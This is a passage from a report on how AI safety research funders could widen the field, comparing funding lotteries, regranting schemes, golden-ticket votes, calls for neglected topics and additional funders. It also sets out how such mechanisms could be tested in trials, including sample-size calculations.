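Newcomers in Avin's model can start anywhere on the map, so replacing an old researcher with a new one usually brings in a new subject. In Sakamoto's *Is Lottery a Better Way of Resource Distribution Than Baseline Funding?* (2023), only some newcomers come from other fields and start at random points. The others come from existing laboratories and start exactly where a current researcher is working. The funder gives part of its money to the most successful researchers. It gives the rest either to five of the 20 researchers, chosen by lottery, or to all 20 in equal shares.

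When every newcomer came from outside, a mixture of competitive and other funding worked best, and it hardly mattered whether the non-competitive part was a lottery or equal shares. When no newcomers came from outside, awarding money by lottery made things worse, because people who repeatedly lost the draw left the field and copies of the remaining researchers replaced them. Equal shares did better because they kept people with unusual projects working long enough to find something. They were clearly better than a lottery when fewer than about a fifth of newcomers came from outside, and the two performed similarly above that.

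A fellow who takes up a mentor's project is like Sakamoto's newcomer from an existing laboratory, while someone who moves into AI safety from economics or security engineering with their own question is more like an outsider. A lottery therefore makes the most sense alongside a newcomer track that recruits from other fields and doesn't assign topics. In a field where established researchers train most newcomers, small, steady grants might preserve more variety.

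### The case for concentration

Some agendas may get more money because they deserve it. Under Kitcher's formula, it is best for everyone to work on the stronger method if it is much more promising, or if there are too few researchers to exhaust it. In the earlier example, if k were 0.01 instead of 0.05, each researcher would make much less difference, and the best choice would be to put all 100 on the stronger method. This would give a 38% chance of success, compared with 31% for an equal split.

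Spreading people thinly is even worse when an approach needs a critical mass. In another version of Kitcher's model, extra researchers help little at first, then a lot, then little again. An approach with half the people it needs reaches 50% of its potential, but one with a tenth reaches only 2.8%. Ten equally promising approaches, each with a tenth of the people it needs, would together achieve 28% of what one fully staffed approach could. A lottery that spreads one-year grants over many agendas might therefore increase the number of agendas funded but produce very little research.

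Urgency can also justify concentration. Kitcher considers a community choosing between two theories with probabilities q₁ and q₂ of being true. Putting everyone on the first brings a benefit of u₁ if it is true and an equal loss if it is false. Working on both brings a smaller benefit, u₂, if the true theory overcomes its problems, which has a probability of p. Dividing the community is better when

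p × u₂ > (q₁ − q₂) × u₁.

If p is 60% and u₂ is half of u₁, the community should divide when the theories' probabilities are 60% and 40%, but not when they are 75% and 25%. If waiting for an answer reduces u₂ to a quarter of u₁, the community should concentrate even at 60% and 40%. Someone who expects dangerous AI within a few years could reasonably prefer safeguards for current models to a mathematical theory that may take decades, but a draw would give both the same chance.

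People also disagree about which work helps at all. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, distinguish making AI reliable at its tasks, preventing social harm and preventing AI from taking control. Reducing a model's tendency to make things up serves the first aim and often the second, but people worried about a takeover may object that it also makes the model more capable. A funder that drew lots across all three aims could pay for projects that work against each other. Jha and colleagues suggest separate pools of reviewers for different ideals of alignment, which would at least let reviewers judge a project by its intended aim. The funder would still have to decide how much money each aim should get.

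A field also does not always benefit from people who deliberately look for something new. Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic landscapes, optimal search and the division of cognitive labor*, argue that seeking novelty is not necessarily the best search strategy, and that an influential earlier simulation had not established a case for dividing researchers between strategies.

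These are good reasons not to give every agenda an equal share, but weaker reasons not to allocate a small part of the budget by lottery. They depend on somebody being able to tell which agendas are most promising, and reviewers' scores predict results poorly even for individual projects. A lottery's results would also partly reflect how promising the agendas are, because researchers tend to apply with ideas they think will work. But researchers also choose agendas that offer jobs and mentors, so a large number of applicants is only modest evidence that an agenda deserves its size.

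### Grants, training places and computing time

For grants, the most promising change is a newcomer track that lets people from other fields propose their own projects. It could change who applies, and a lottery would then protect unusual proposals that pass the screen. A reserve based on career stage would probably do little. Reserving money for a neglected subject is more direct, and people do apply for it. The Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports work on AI systems that accept correction from people, received more than 100 applications in its first round and gave eight of them a total of $132,000. Some applicants may have relabelled work they were already doing, but the response suggests that small agendas attract few proposals partly because little money is available for them.

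Training places are different because mentors largely determine the topics. A lottery among applicants to an interpretability stream changes who studies interpretability but not how many people do. A lottery among mentors wouldn't necessarily help either. If MATS had chosen its winter 2024–25 mentors at random, interpretability would on average have had 11 places instead of 7, and oversight and control 8 instead of 11, leaving the mix about as concentrated as before. Reserving places for mentors in small agendas would have a more predictable effect.

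Awarding computing time could narrow the mix of research agendas even if a funder shares it out fairly, because only people who run experiments apply for it. Suppose a funder awards $8 million in grants by lottery, with 30% going to unusual agendas and the rest to mainstream ones, and $2 million in computing time, with only 5% going to unusual agendas. The unusual agendas would receive 25% of the total instead of 30%. Giving priority to first-time users would bring in new people, but probably not from agendas that don't need computing time. The funder could compensate by offering salaries of similar value to researchers who work without it.

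Within experimental work, however, a lottery has an advantage over equal shares. Sakamoto notes that dividing resources equally fails if each share is too small to support any research. In the earlier example, splitting a million GPU hours equally among 300 starter applicants would give each about 3,300 hours, which is a third of a starter award and too few for many experiments.

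## Would more decision-makers widen the field more than chance?

Giving more people their own grant budgets could widen AI safety research more than a lottery would, but only if those people disagree with each other and come across different projects. That is only partly true of the people who hold such budgets today. Calls for proposals on neglected topics are more reliable, because the funder chooses the topic before anyone applies. Only new large funders would make funding less concentrated, and they would also make it easier for a harmful project to find a backer.

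### Regranting

Regranting gives several individuals their own budgets to award without a committee. At least three organisations do this for AI safety.

#### The Survival and Flourishing Fund

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has about 40 "Speculators", who each control a typical budget of $400,000 and an average one of around $500,000, according to SFF (2025). Jaan Tallinn supplies the money. The scheme works as follows:

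1. An applicant submits a full application, which also counts as a request for money from SFF's next main round.
2. Any Speculator can approve a grant alone, sometimes within a week.
3. SFF subtracts the grant from that Speculator's budget.
4. Evaluators in the next main round judge how valuable the grant was, and SFF refills the budget accordingly.

In SFF's example, a Speculator with $200,000 gives an institute $50,000. The evaluators judge this grant to be equivalent to $33,000 spent on the round's best project, and Tallinn has decided to pay back three times the judged value. The Speculator gets $99,000 and now has $249,000. If the evaluators had judged the value to be $10,000, the Speculator would have got back $30,000 and ended with $180,000. The Speculator breaks even at a judged value of about $16,700.

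Speculators can therefore afford to back projects that the evaluators find mediocre, but anyone who keeps backing projects the evaluators consider worthless will run out of money. This may protect quality, but it also shifts money towards people who agree with the main round's evaluators. Five of the nine evaluators that SFF (2025) named for that year's round are also on its public list of Speculators. SFF ignores a Speculator's own scores when it values that person's grants, but it doesn't say that it ignores other Speculators' scores.

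The scheme does help unusual proposals in one way. An application needs a Speculation Grant to be guaranteed a place in the main round, so one enthusiast among 40 can get it through the screen.

#### Manifund

Manifund (2025) gives regrantors at least $100,000 each and can pay a grant within a week of their recommendation. It mostly avoids professional grantmakers because they already have other ways to direct money. The 2025 programme, which ran until mid-2026, made 146 grants worth $2.0 million. Adding up the grants in Manifund's *Where regrantors give* shows that Neel Nanda and Joel Becker gave about 40% of the money. The effective number of regrantors was about 8. That is many independent decision-makers for $2 million, but the sum is less than 0.4% of the 2025 total in Manifund's funder table.

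Manifund's favourite success is Timaeus, which received its first $143,000 from four regrantors in 2023. It later merged with Resolution, which won $160 million from Coefficient Giving. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) treats the original grant like a start-up investment and values it at $7.6 million, more than all the money Manifund had regranted. But this is a fundraising post that picked its best results in hindsight, and it counts money raised rather than research. It also takes the largest funder's approval as proof of success, so a regrantor who backed an excellent project that Coefficient Giving never funded would get no credit.

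A smaller grant is better evidence of breadth. In 2023 Becker paid $7,200 for Rob Long to spend five weeks researching AI consciousness. Long went on to found Eleos AI, which studies the welfare of AI systems and has since raised more than $2 million.

#### Lightcone Commons

Lightcone Commons lets funders give "direct grantors" a budget to spend immediately. *Lightcone Commons* (2026), Oliver Habryka's post launching the platform, explains how grantors can recover what they spend. If a grantor gives a project $10,000, the first $10,000 that the next round awards to the project goes back into the grantor's budget. If the round awards the project nothing, the grantor loses the $10,000, although Habryka encourages funders to refund part of it when a project narrowly misses out. Funders can check each grant themselves, have staff run through a checklist, or let the money go out without review.

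It is too early to judge the results. Habryka expected few direct grants in the first round, and by 1 November the platform had published no list of recipients.

More evaluators could also relieve overworked ones. *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026), by someone who evaluates for both SFF and Lightcone Commons, describes a 2026 SFF round with more than 200 applications and an expected workload of 30 hours, or about nine minutes per application. One reason it gives for welcoming the new platform is that evaluators there can stick to subjects they know.

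#### One network or several?

SFF and Lightcone Commons rely on many of the same people. Of the 15 evaluators Lightcone Commons had confirmed by November, five are among SFF's 18 publicly named Speculators, and another, Richard Ngo, is a Manifund regrantor. More than half of the Speculators are anonymous, so the overlap with SFF could be larger. Evaluators join Lightcone Commons when a funder brings them or Habryka selects them.

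Manifund's regrantors are mostly different people. None of those who made grants in the 2025 programme is on SFF's public list, and their employers include rival AI companies, testing organisations and think tanks. But they often choose the same projects as each other. Of the 20 projects that received the most, 12 got money from at least two regrantors, and those 12 received about three-quarters of the money. Five regrantors gave the think tank Forethought a total of $365,000.

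Some of this comes from regrantors following each other. According to Manifund's *Why self-fund your regranting*, two people added money to the first Timaeus grant because a third had endorsed it. But regrantors also paid for projects that a panel might well have rejected, including $80,000 for research on how AI systems should reason about agents they can never communicate with, and $100,000 for a feature film about people gradually losing power to AI.

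People in one network can disagree strongly, and SFF encourages such disagreement by dividing its evaluators into Main, Fairness and Freedom tracks. Its 2025 Fairness evaluators included Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, who study the divide between AI safety and AI ethics. Finding people who know different applicants is harder. Manifund's *Who we'd like as regrantors* (2026) lists 34 people, but only one under "people with interesting networks", a student on leave to work at Constellation, an AI safety research centre. Manifund admits that the list "could use more of this". Giving a budget to someone outside the field would probably add more variety than giving one to another insider.

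### Golden tickets

A golden ticket lets a single reviewer overrule the panel. Funders usually average reviewers' scores, and *Choose Your Moments* (Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader, 2023) points out that novel ideas are less likely to get consistently high scores. Under averaging, a proposal with scores of 9, 4 and 4 loses to one with three 6s, even though only the first has a reviewer who strongly supports it.

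The Villum Foundation, a private Danish funder, has used golden tickets in its Villum Experiment programme since 2017. It calls them decisive votes. Villum Foundation's *Villum Experiment selection process* (2025) sets out the main steps:

1. Three members of a 21-person panel independently rate each anonymous proposal for originality, impact and appropriateness.
2. Each panel member can cast one decisive vote.
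3. The foundation ranks the fundable proposals by their ratings.
4. It then checks applicants' CVs and disqualifies anyone who fails.
5. It tries to fund every remaining proposal that received a decisive vote.

Panel members can champion a proposal only if they read it. Suppose two of the 21 panel members favour an unusual research agenda, and the funder assigns three readers to each proposal at random. A given proposal then has only a 27% chance of reaching at least one of the two. Villum improves the odds by sending proposals to specialist sub-panels, but that helps less if a subject has no specialists. An AI safety funder could instead let reviewers browse all the proposals before using their tickets.

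There is little evidence about results. Aarhus University's *Experiential affordances of research grant conditions* reports interviews with 24 recipients about their experience of the grant, and the university has money from the foundation to study the programme. Villum also hides applicants' names, so a study of the whole programme couldn't easily separate the effect of the votes from the effect of anonymity. Wang found that choosing rejected conference papers by one unusually enthusiastic score did about as well as a lottery, though a reviewer with only one vote may know more than a high score conveys.

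Wang also cites more encouraging evidence from ARPA-E, an American energy research agency where programme directors choose projects without a panel. Goldstein and Kearney (2024) found that the directors favoured proposals on which reviewers disagreed, without significantly reducing projects' short-term performance. This supports giving individuals discretion, but the directors could choose many projects and weigh them against each other, while a reviewer with a golden ticket chooses one.

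The US National Science Foundation proposed golden-ticket trials in its 2027 budget request. Wang notes that the proposal includes no outcome evaluation. The same request would cut the agency's funding by 54% (Zhang, 2026), so the trials could run while ordinary proposals compete for far fewer awards.

### Calls for neglected topics

A lottery tends to fund the mix of topics that applicants submit, while a call for proposals can set the topic in advance. The Corrigibility Research Fund spent its whole first round, $132,000, on research into AI systems that accept correction. If 2% of the proposals in a general lottery were about corrigibility, the funder would need to give away about $6.6 million to provide the same amount for that topic on average.

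The Corrigibility Research Fund began when a donor, Peter McCluskey, and a researcher, Max Harms, discussed how little money alignment research received. According to the fund's announcement, nearly all AI safety funding goes to evaluations, control or interpretability, but there is no full breakdown of grants by agenda to check this against. Harms chose the winners and deliberately took risks on people new to the field. Grants ranged from $1,500 to $35,000, and recipients included a robotics founder changing careers, an undergraduate and a physician.

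The selection depended heavily on one person's judgement. In the Corrigibility Research Fund's *How I'm Evaluating Corrigibility Grant Applications*, Harms describes giving a language model a written account of his method and asking it for a second opinion. Their first ratings matched for 73% of applications. Harms admits that rejecting every application would have matched his ratings slightly more often, because he had rated about 75% as "not promising".

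Setting the topic didn't guarantee a range of approaches. Many applications resembled each other. Harms had hoped for more philosophy, mathematics and work on how corrigibility training affects the AI systems themselves, but almost nobody proposed any of these. A funder that wants a particular approach may have to ask for it by name or recruit someone to try it.

A much larger call in 2026 covered multi-agent safety, the study of dangers that arise when AI systems interact. Manifund reports that Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, ARIA, the Cooperative AI Foundation and Google.org together offered up to $10 million, in grants of up to $1 million. If they spend it all, they will fund at least ten projects on one topic. The call closed in August, and the funders had announced no winners by 1 November.

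Calls can also reach people no regrantor knows. The first round of UK AISI's Alignment Project drew applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. But someone still has to notice that a topic is neglected and decide it deserves money. A good idea that fits no announced topic has a better chance in a general round, with or without a lottery.

### More large funders

In July 2026 a donor adviser argued that two funders the size of Coefficient Giving would be better than one twice as large. He acknowledges that he could gain if donors spread their money around, since he runs an advisory business for wealthy donors and manages a small fund of his own.

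Under Manifund's forecasts for 2026, doubling Coefficient Giving's budget would reduce the effective number of funders from 3.0 to 2.0. Adding a second funder of the same size instead would bring in the same amount of money but raise the effective number to 3.8.

The adviser is mainly concerned about organisations that get most of their budget from one funder. A single programme officer can then decide whether such an organisation survives, and often nobody else could replace the money. He says he has sat in strategy meetings where organisations asked what Coefficient Giving would think of a plan. He also doubts that any large funder can more than double its grants in a year, so new money might sit unspent if it all went to existing funders.

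A second funder would protect organisations against the first one's collapse even if both had identical tastes. It is less certain to widen research, since it might hire from the same small pool of grantmakers. Suppose each funder would back half of all good unusual projects. If they decide independently, 75% of those projects will find a backer. If the second copies the first's decision in 80% of cases and decides independently in the rest, only 55% will. New grantmakers would probably also make worse choices at first, and the two funders might sometimes pay for the same work by mistake.

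### The unilateralist's curse

When several people can each act alone, a harmful action will happen if just one of them misjudges it. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. In the invented example below, each person decides independently, with a 5% chance of backing a particular harmful project and a 20% chance of backing a good but unusual one.

| People with money to give | Harmful project finds a backer | Good project finds a backer | Harmful project finds two | Good project finds two |
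|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 20% | – | – |
| 5 | 23% | 67% | 2% | 26% |
| 15 | 54% | 96% | 17% | 83% |
| 40 | 87% | over 99% | 60% | over 99% |

The first few decision-makers add a lot of variety. Going from 15 to 40 decision-makers hardly helps the good project, but makes the harmful one much more likely to get money. If each grant needed a second backer, 15 people would fund the good project more often than five people acting alone, and the harmful one less often. Requiring a second backer would slow grants down, which matters less for a two-year project than for an urgent one.

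People may also disagree about which projects are harmful. The Corrigibility Research Fund needed only one donor and one manager to start. One commenter on its launch argued that public work on corrigibility does more harm than good, because an AI system that obeys its controllers could give a few people enormous power. Harms disagreed, but offered to consider funding good arguments against his own position.

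The donor adviser replies that a single dominant funder can also make harmful grants, with no peer to dissuade it. He expects fewer than 15 funders of comparable size and thinks they could share information. This is reasonable for a few large institutions but less reassuring for dozens of regrantors who value speed. People from one network might also all miss the same danger, and then a second signature would add little protection.

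Existing schemes handle disagreement differently. Lightcone Commons gives funders no way to block each other's grants. In 2026 SFF asked a panel of nine outside organisations for non-binding opinions on 30 to 35 disputed grants. A funder may also change its mind too late to withhold the money. In October SFF withdrew a grant recommendation over the recipient's public statements, but it had already paid that person a Speculation Grant.

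### How the options compare

Nobody has tested these options against each other in AI safety, so the entries below are judgements based on the evidence for each.

| Option | Breadth | Quality | Speed | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial lottery | Keeps the applicants' mix of topics after the screen | Small loss if the screen is good | About the same as ordinary review | The screen misses a harmful project |
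| Early-career reserve | Adds new people, but not necessarily new topics | Small loss, or a gain if reviewers underrate newcomers | About the same as ordinary review | Newcomers continue their supervisors' work |
| Regranting | Depends on how much regrantors' views and contacts differ | Some notable successes, but no comparison group | Often days or weeks | One person's mistake is enough |
| Golden tickets | Adds a few unusual proposals per round | No good evidence of a gain over a lottery | About the same as ordinary review | Reviewers favour their own interests |
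| Calls for neglected topics | Directly expands the chosen topic | Depends on who applies | Usually months | The funder chooses a poor topic |
| More large funders | Could be large if their advisers differ | Probably lower at first | Slow to set up, but adds capacity later | Harmful projects have more possible backers |

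## How could an AI safety funder test these mechanisms?

A funder can run two easily confused experiments with a lottery. Comparing the winners and losers of one draw measures the effect of the funding, as in the New Zealand study of Explorer Grants. To find out whether a lottery chooses better projects than a panel, the funder has to randomly assign applications or whole rounds to different selection rules, then compare the projects each rule funds.

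| What chance decides | What the funder compares | What it learns |
|---|---|---|
| Which applicants win | Winners and losers | What a grant changes |
| Which applications go to a panel and which to a lottery | The projects each rule funds | Which rule chooses better from the same applicants |
| Which rounds use a panel and which use a lottery | Everyone who applies, and the projects funded | Whether the rule also changes who applies |

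Researchers from HERC, the Oxford health economics centre, took part in the New Zealand study. HERC describes the study as a proof of concept and plans to continue the work with the British Academy, whose larger draws may show more clearly what small grants achieve.

### How many projects a trial needs

The standard formula for comparing two equal groups is

projects per group = 2 × (1.96 + z)² / d².

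Here d is the difference the funder wants to detect, in standard deviations of the outcome, and 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% false-positive rate in a two-sided test. The value of z is 0.84 for 80% power and 1.28 for 90%, where power is the trial's chance of detecting a difference of size d if one exists.

| Difference to detect | Projects per group, 80% power | Projects per group, 90% power |
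|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 393 | 526 |
| 0.4 | 99 | 132 |
| 0.6 | 44 | 59 |

Stafford, Rombach and colleagues (2024), in *Where next for partial randomisation of research funding?*, work through a hypothetical trial at a British health research programme. The programme would randomly assign each application that passed a minimum quality check to either a lottery or the usual committee. Detecting a difference of 0.4 with 90% power would take 264 funded projects, or 1,320 applications if one in five succeeds. With 180 suitable applications a year, awarding the grants would take 7.3 years. The trial would measure benefit to patients, so the final results would arrive around year 17.

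AI safety projects can produce results sooner, but the rounds are small. Suppose the grantmaking.ai round had drawn its 33 winners at random from the 91 endorsed applications, leaving 58 losers. With 80% power, the smallest detectable effect of winning would have been 2.80 × √(1/33 + 1/58), or about 0.61 standard deviations, which means the average winner would have to do better than about 73% of losers. An effect that large is possible for someone who couldn't do the research without a grant, but unlikely for a team with other income.

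Differences between selection rules are probably smaller still. In the bell-curve model, with a correlation of 0.3 between scores and quality, choosing by lottery among the 91 instead of funding the top 33 lowers average quality by 0.14 standard deviations. Detecting that difference would take about 760 funded projects under each rule, or 23 rounds of 33 grants each. If the funder measured quality using expert ratings with a reliability of 0.5, it would need twice as many. An ordinary trial could therefore rule out a very large loss of quality, but a funder of this size would be unlikely to detect the expected loss of 0.14 standard deviations.

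Randomising whole rounds requires even more projects, because projects in the same round tend to resemble each other. For example, a round that opens just after a large laboratory closes may attract unusually experienced people. If such differences between rounds account for 5% of the variation in results, a trial with 33 grants per round needs 2.6 times as many projects. The 393 projects in the table become about 1,020, or 31 rounds, under each rule.

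A funder can study who applies sooner than it can study what the grants produce, because each call has more applicants than winners. In an example from Stafford and colleagues, a call with 100 applications, three investigators on each and a 10% success rate provides 300 people for a study of who applies, but only ten projects for a study of what the grants produced. A funder that chose at random whether to announce a panel or a lottery for each round could learn fairly soon whether the lottery attracted more newcomers, though it would still need a good number of rounds.

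### A workable design

A funder can learn more from each grant if reviewers score every application before the draw:

1. Before the call opens, the funder publishes the outcomes it will measure and how it will analyse them.
2. Reviewers screen out harmful and incompetent proposals, then independently score all the others.
3. People who don't know the scores sort the applications by research agenda.
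4. The funder supports a small top group outright and draws the other winners from the middle group, recording each application's chance.
5. It follows winners and losers for two years, asking both the same questions.
6. It shares the data with other funders in a common format.

The draw lets the funder see results from projects that a ranking would have rejected. If winners with high scores do no better than winners with low scores, ranking the middle group would have gained little. If they do much better, the funder can estimate how much quality was lost by using a draw. This comparison uses each project's exact score, not just which rule selected it, so it needs far fewer projects than comparing two separate rules. In the same model, with ten projects funded outright and 23 drawn from the other 81 each round, detecting a link between scores and quality would take about 250 funded projects,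 or eight rounds. Comparing two rules would take about 1,500 projects, or 46 rounds.

The shortcut assumes that quality rises linearly with scores and that reviewers score just as carefully when a draw will follow. It also can't show whether a lottery changes who applies. Because everyone in the top group gets funded, the funder can't learn from this design how funding affects the strongest applicants.

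The middle group has to be large enough for the funder to learn something from it. Bieri, Roser and colleagues (2021) report in *Face-to-face panel meetings versus remote evaluation of fellowship applications* that Swiss panels used random selection for only 8 of 134 applications. Draws that small may be a sensible way to break ties, but a funder would need decades to learn much from them.

#### Following the losers

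Unlike winners, unsuccessful applicants have no reason to answer a funder's emails. Manifund requires winners of the grantmaking.ai round to post public updates every quarter and report other funding, but sets out no follow-up for other applicants. Even winners can be hard to track. *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates*, a review of a blog's small-grants programme, reports that many recipients hadn't sent an update, partly because the request went to their spam folders.

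Missing survey replies could reverse the result. Suppose 30 of 33 winners reply and 24 of them still work in AI safety, while 29 of 58 losers reply and 20 still do. Among those who replied, 80% of winners and 69% of losers are still in the field. But if all the missing winners had left and all the missing losers had stayed, the true figures would be 73% of winners and 84% of losers. Paying each loser $200 to complete the survey would cost $11,600, about 1% of a $1 million round. The funder could also look up everyone's current job in public sources, using the same method for both groups.

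#### Pooling data

One busy funder could collect enough projects fairly quickly. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes many small grants in AI safety, paid out 327 grants in the 16 months to April 2023, though not all of these were for research. At that rate, 250 grants would take about a year. The organisers of grantmaking.ai planned to give away about $1 million a month if their first round went well, according to *We’re building grantmaking.ai*. Eight rounds could then take eight months, plus two years of follow-up.

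Pooling results across funders helps smaller funders most. If UK AISI had chosen its 60 Alignment Project winners by lottery from the 101 applications on its shortlist, the smallest effect it could have detected would have been about 0.57 standard deviations. Combining that draw with the hypothetical one at grantmaking.ai would lower the figure to 0.42. The analysis would have to compare winners and losers within each draw before combining the results, because applicants and grant sizes differ too much between the funders.

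Funders may not agree to share a trial. Merle Jacob, a professor of research policy who reviewed an earlier version of Stafford and colleagues' paper, objected that real cases with several funders are rare and raise problems of authority. Jacob suggested running the trial across several of one funder's schemes instead. AI safety funders can probably cooperate more easily than national agencies, since some already share evaluators and applications. They could start with a common list of outcomes. *ARMA Research Evaluation SIG Drop-In Session* (Stafford, 2025) describes plans for a standard set of measures for trials of research funding, covering the number of applications, how innovative and good the projects are, and the effort the process takes.

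### Outcomes that fit the question

A funder that wants to widen the field needs to measure what work it funds as well as its quality. Four outcomes would cover most of this: the effective number of agendas among awards, the share of first-time winners, blind expert ratings after two years, and the number of people still in the field. A funder or applicant could inflate any of them without widening the field or improving the research.

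#### The effective number of agendas

A funder can raise the effective number of agendas by splitting one popular agenda into two, and applicants can raise it by giving ordinary projects unusual labels. Both are harder if the funder sorts applications into a fixed list of agendas before deciding which to fund. The funder should also calculate the number by dollars as well as by grants, or it could appear to support ten agendas while giving nine of them token amounts.

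The usual formula also makes small rounds look more concentrated than they are, because a few awards can't cover many agendas. Suppose a funder's choices would have an effective number of 20 over thousands of awards. On average, the formula would give about 13 for a round of 33 awards and about 7 for a round of ten. To correct this, the funder can find the share of all possible pairs of awards in which both belong to the same agenda, and divide one by that share. It should compare the result with the same figure for all applications to see how selection changed the concentration.

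#### First-time winners

Established teams can increase the share of first-time winners by naming a junior member as leader, as some Hubble teams may have done. The share also tends to be higher for newer funders, because nearly all winners in a new scheme are first-time winners. A funder would do better to record whether anyone on the team has held an AI safety grant or fellowship before, and whether the project continues a former mentor's work.

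#### Blind ratings after two years

Expert raters would read the work of winners and losers without knowing who won or how. Teams could still improve their ratings with polished summaries, so raters should see the research itself. Raters may also recognise well-known projects. Asking them to guess which projects won would show how often the blinding failed.

Like citations, the ratings could reflect tastes that the raters share with the original panel. Using raters from several agendas and reporting each group's scores separately would at least show where the groups disagree. A two-year deadline also favours work that produces quick results over mathematical theory.

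A funder can learn little about rare successes from average ratings. If 2% of projects turned out to be outstanding under one rule and 4% under another, the second rule might be far more valuable. But detecting that difference with 80% power would take about 1,140 projects under each rule. A funder should describe its outstanding projects in detail, but it shouldn't choose a rule because one of them happened to be selected by lottery.

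#### People still in the field

A funder can inflate its retention figures by choosing people who were already committed to AI safety, or by counting any job at an AI company as safety work. Both are easier to prevent if the funder defines the field beforehand and compares winners only with people who lost the same draw. A real increase in retention isn't always good either, since someone may stay because the grant pays for an approach that has already failed. Recording each person's research agenda as well as their employer would show whether newcomers were still pursuing their own ideas or had moved into a larger agenda.

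### Shorter tests

A funder can learn about its reviewers within a single round by having two panels score the same applications. It could choose one panel in the usual way and fill the other with people from small agendas and neighbouring fields. Only the usual panel's decisions need to count. If each panel picked 33 of 91 applications at random, they would have about 12 picks in common, and rarely 17 or more. The agendas of the applications that only one panel picked would show whether the usual panel is harder on unfamiliar work.

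Both panels should record their scores before and after discussion. Wang cites a 2012 study by Fogelholm and colleagues in which two panels scored the same 65 proposals. The two panels' scores after discussion agreed no better than the averages of their members' earlier scores. Wang also cites a study by Carpenter and colleagues in which discussion moved about one application in ten across a hypothetical funding line, more often below it than above it.

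To learn which panel chooses better, the funder can use a method that Bendiscioli and colleagues describe. It funds every application that both panels choose, rejects those that neither chooses, and draws lots among the rest. If each panel chooses 33 applications and they agree on 20, the lottery picks 13 of the 26 disputed ones. Following those 13 would gradually show which panel's judgement was better, without funding anything that both panels had turned down.

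A similar test could measure the effect of hiding names. Half of each application's reviewers would see who wrote it and half wouldn't, so every applicant would get the same treatment. The funder would then compare the two sets of scores separately for famous and unknown applicants. Bendiscioli and colleagues warn that removing the title page achieves nothing if names appear elsewhere in the proposal.

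The cheapest test is to re-run a past round under other rules. Suppose 31 of 91 endorsed applications were on unusual agendas and the panel funded three of them. Simulating a lottery thousands of times would show that it funds about 11 of the unusual applications on average, and between 7 and 15 in roughly 95% of draws. Chance would be very unlikely to produce a result as low as three, but the panel might have funded so few because the unusual applications were weaker. The funder could test a newcomer reserve or a golden ticket in the same way, if it kept each reviewer's scores.

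A funder can also re-run a round to compare quality when the rejected work has results, as Wang did with conference papers. Wang treated two rules as equivalent only if the likely range of the difference between them fell entirely within five citation percentile points either way. This is stricter than failing to find a difference, which can happen just because a study is small. But Wang set the margin after seeing preliminary results, and a funder should set its own beforehand.

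Funders rarely know how rejected projects turned out, so re-running a past round under a different rule will usually show only how the mix of awards would have changed. It can't show who would have applied under that rule. But it needs no new grants, and outsiders could do it for grantmaking.ai, whose organisers promised to publish every application, review and decision.
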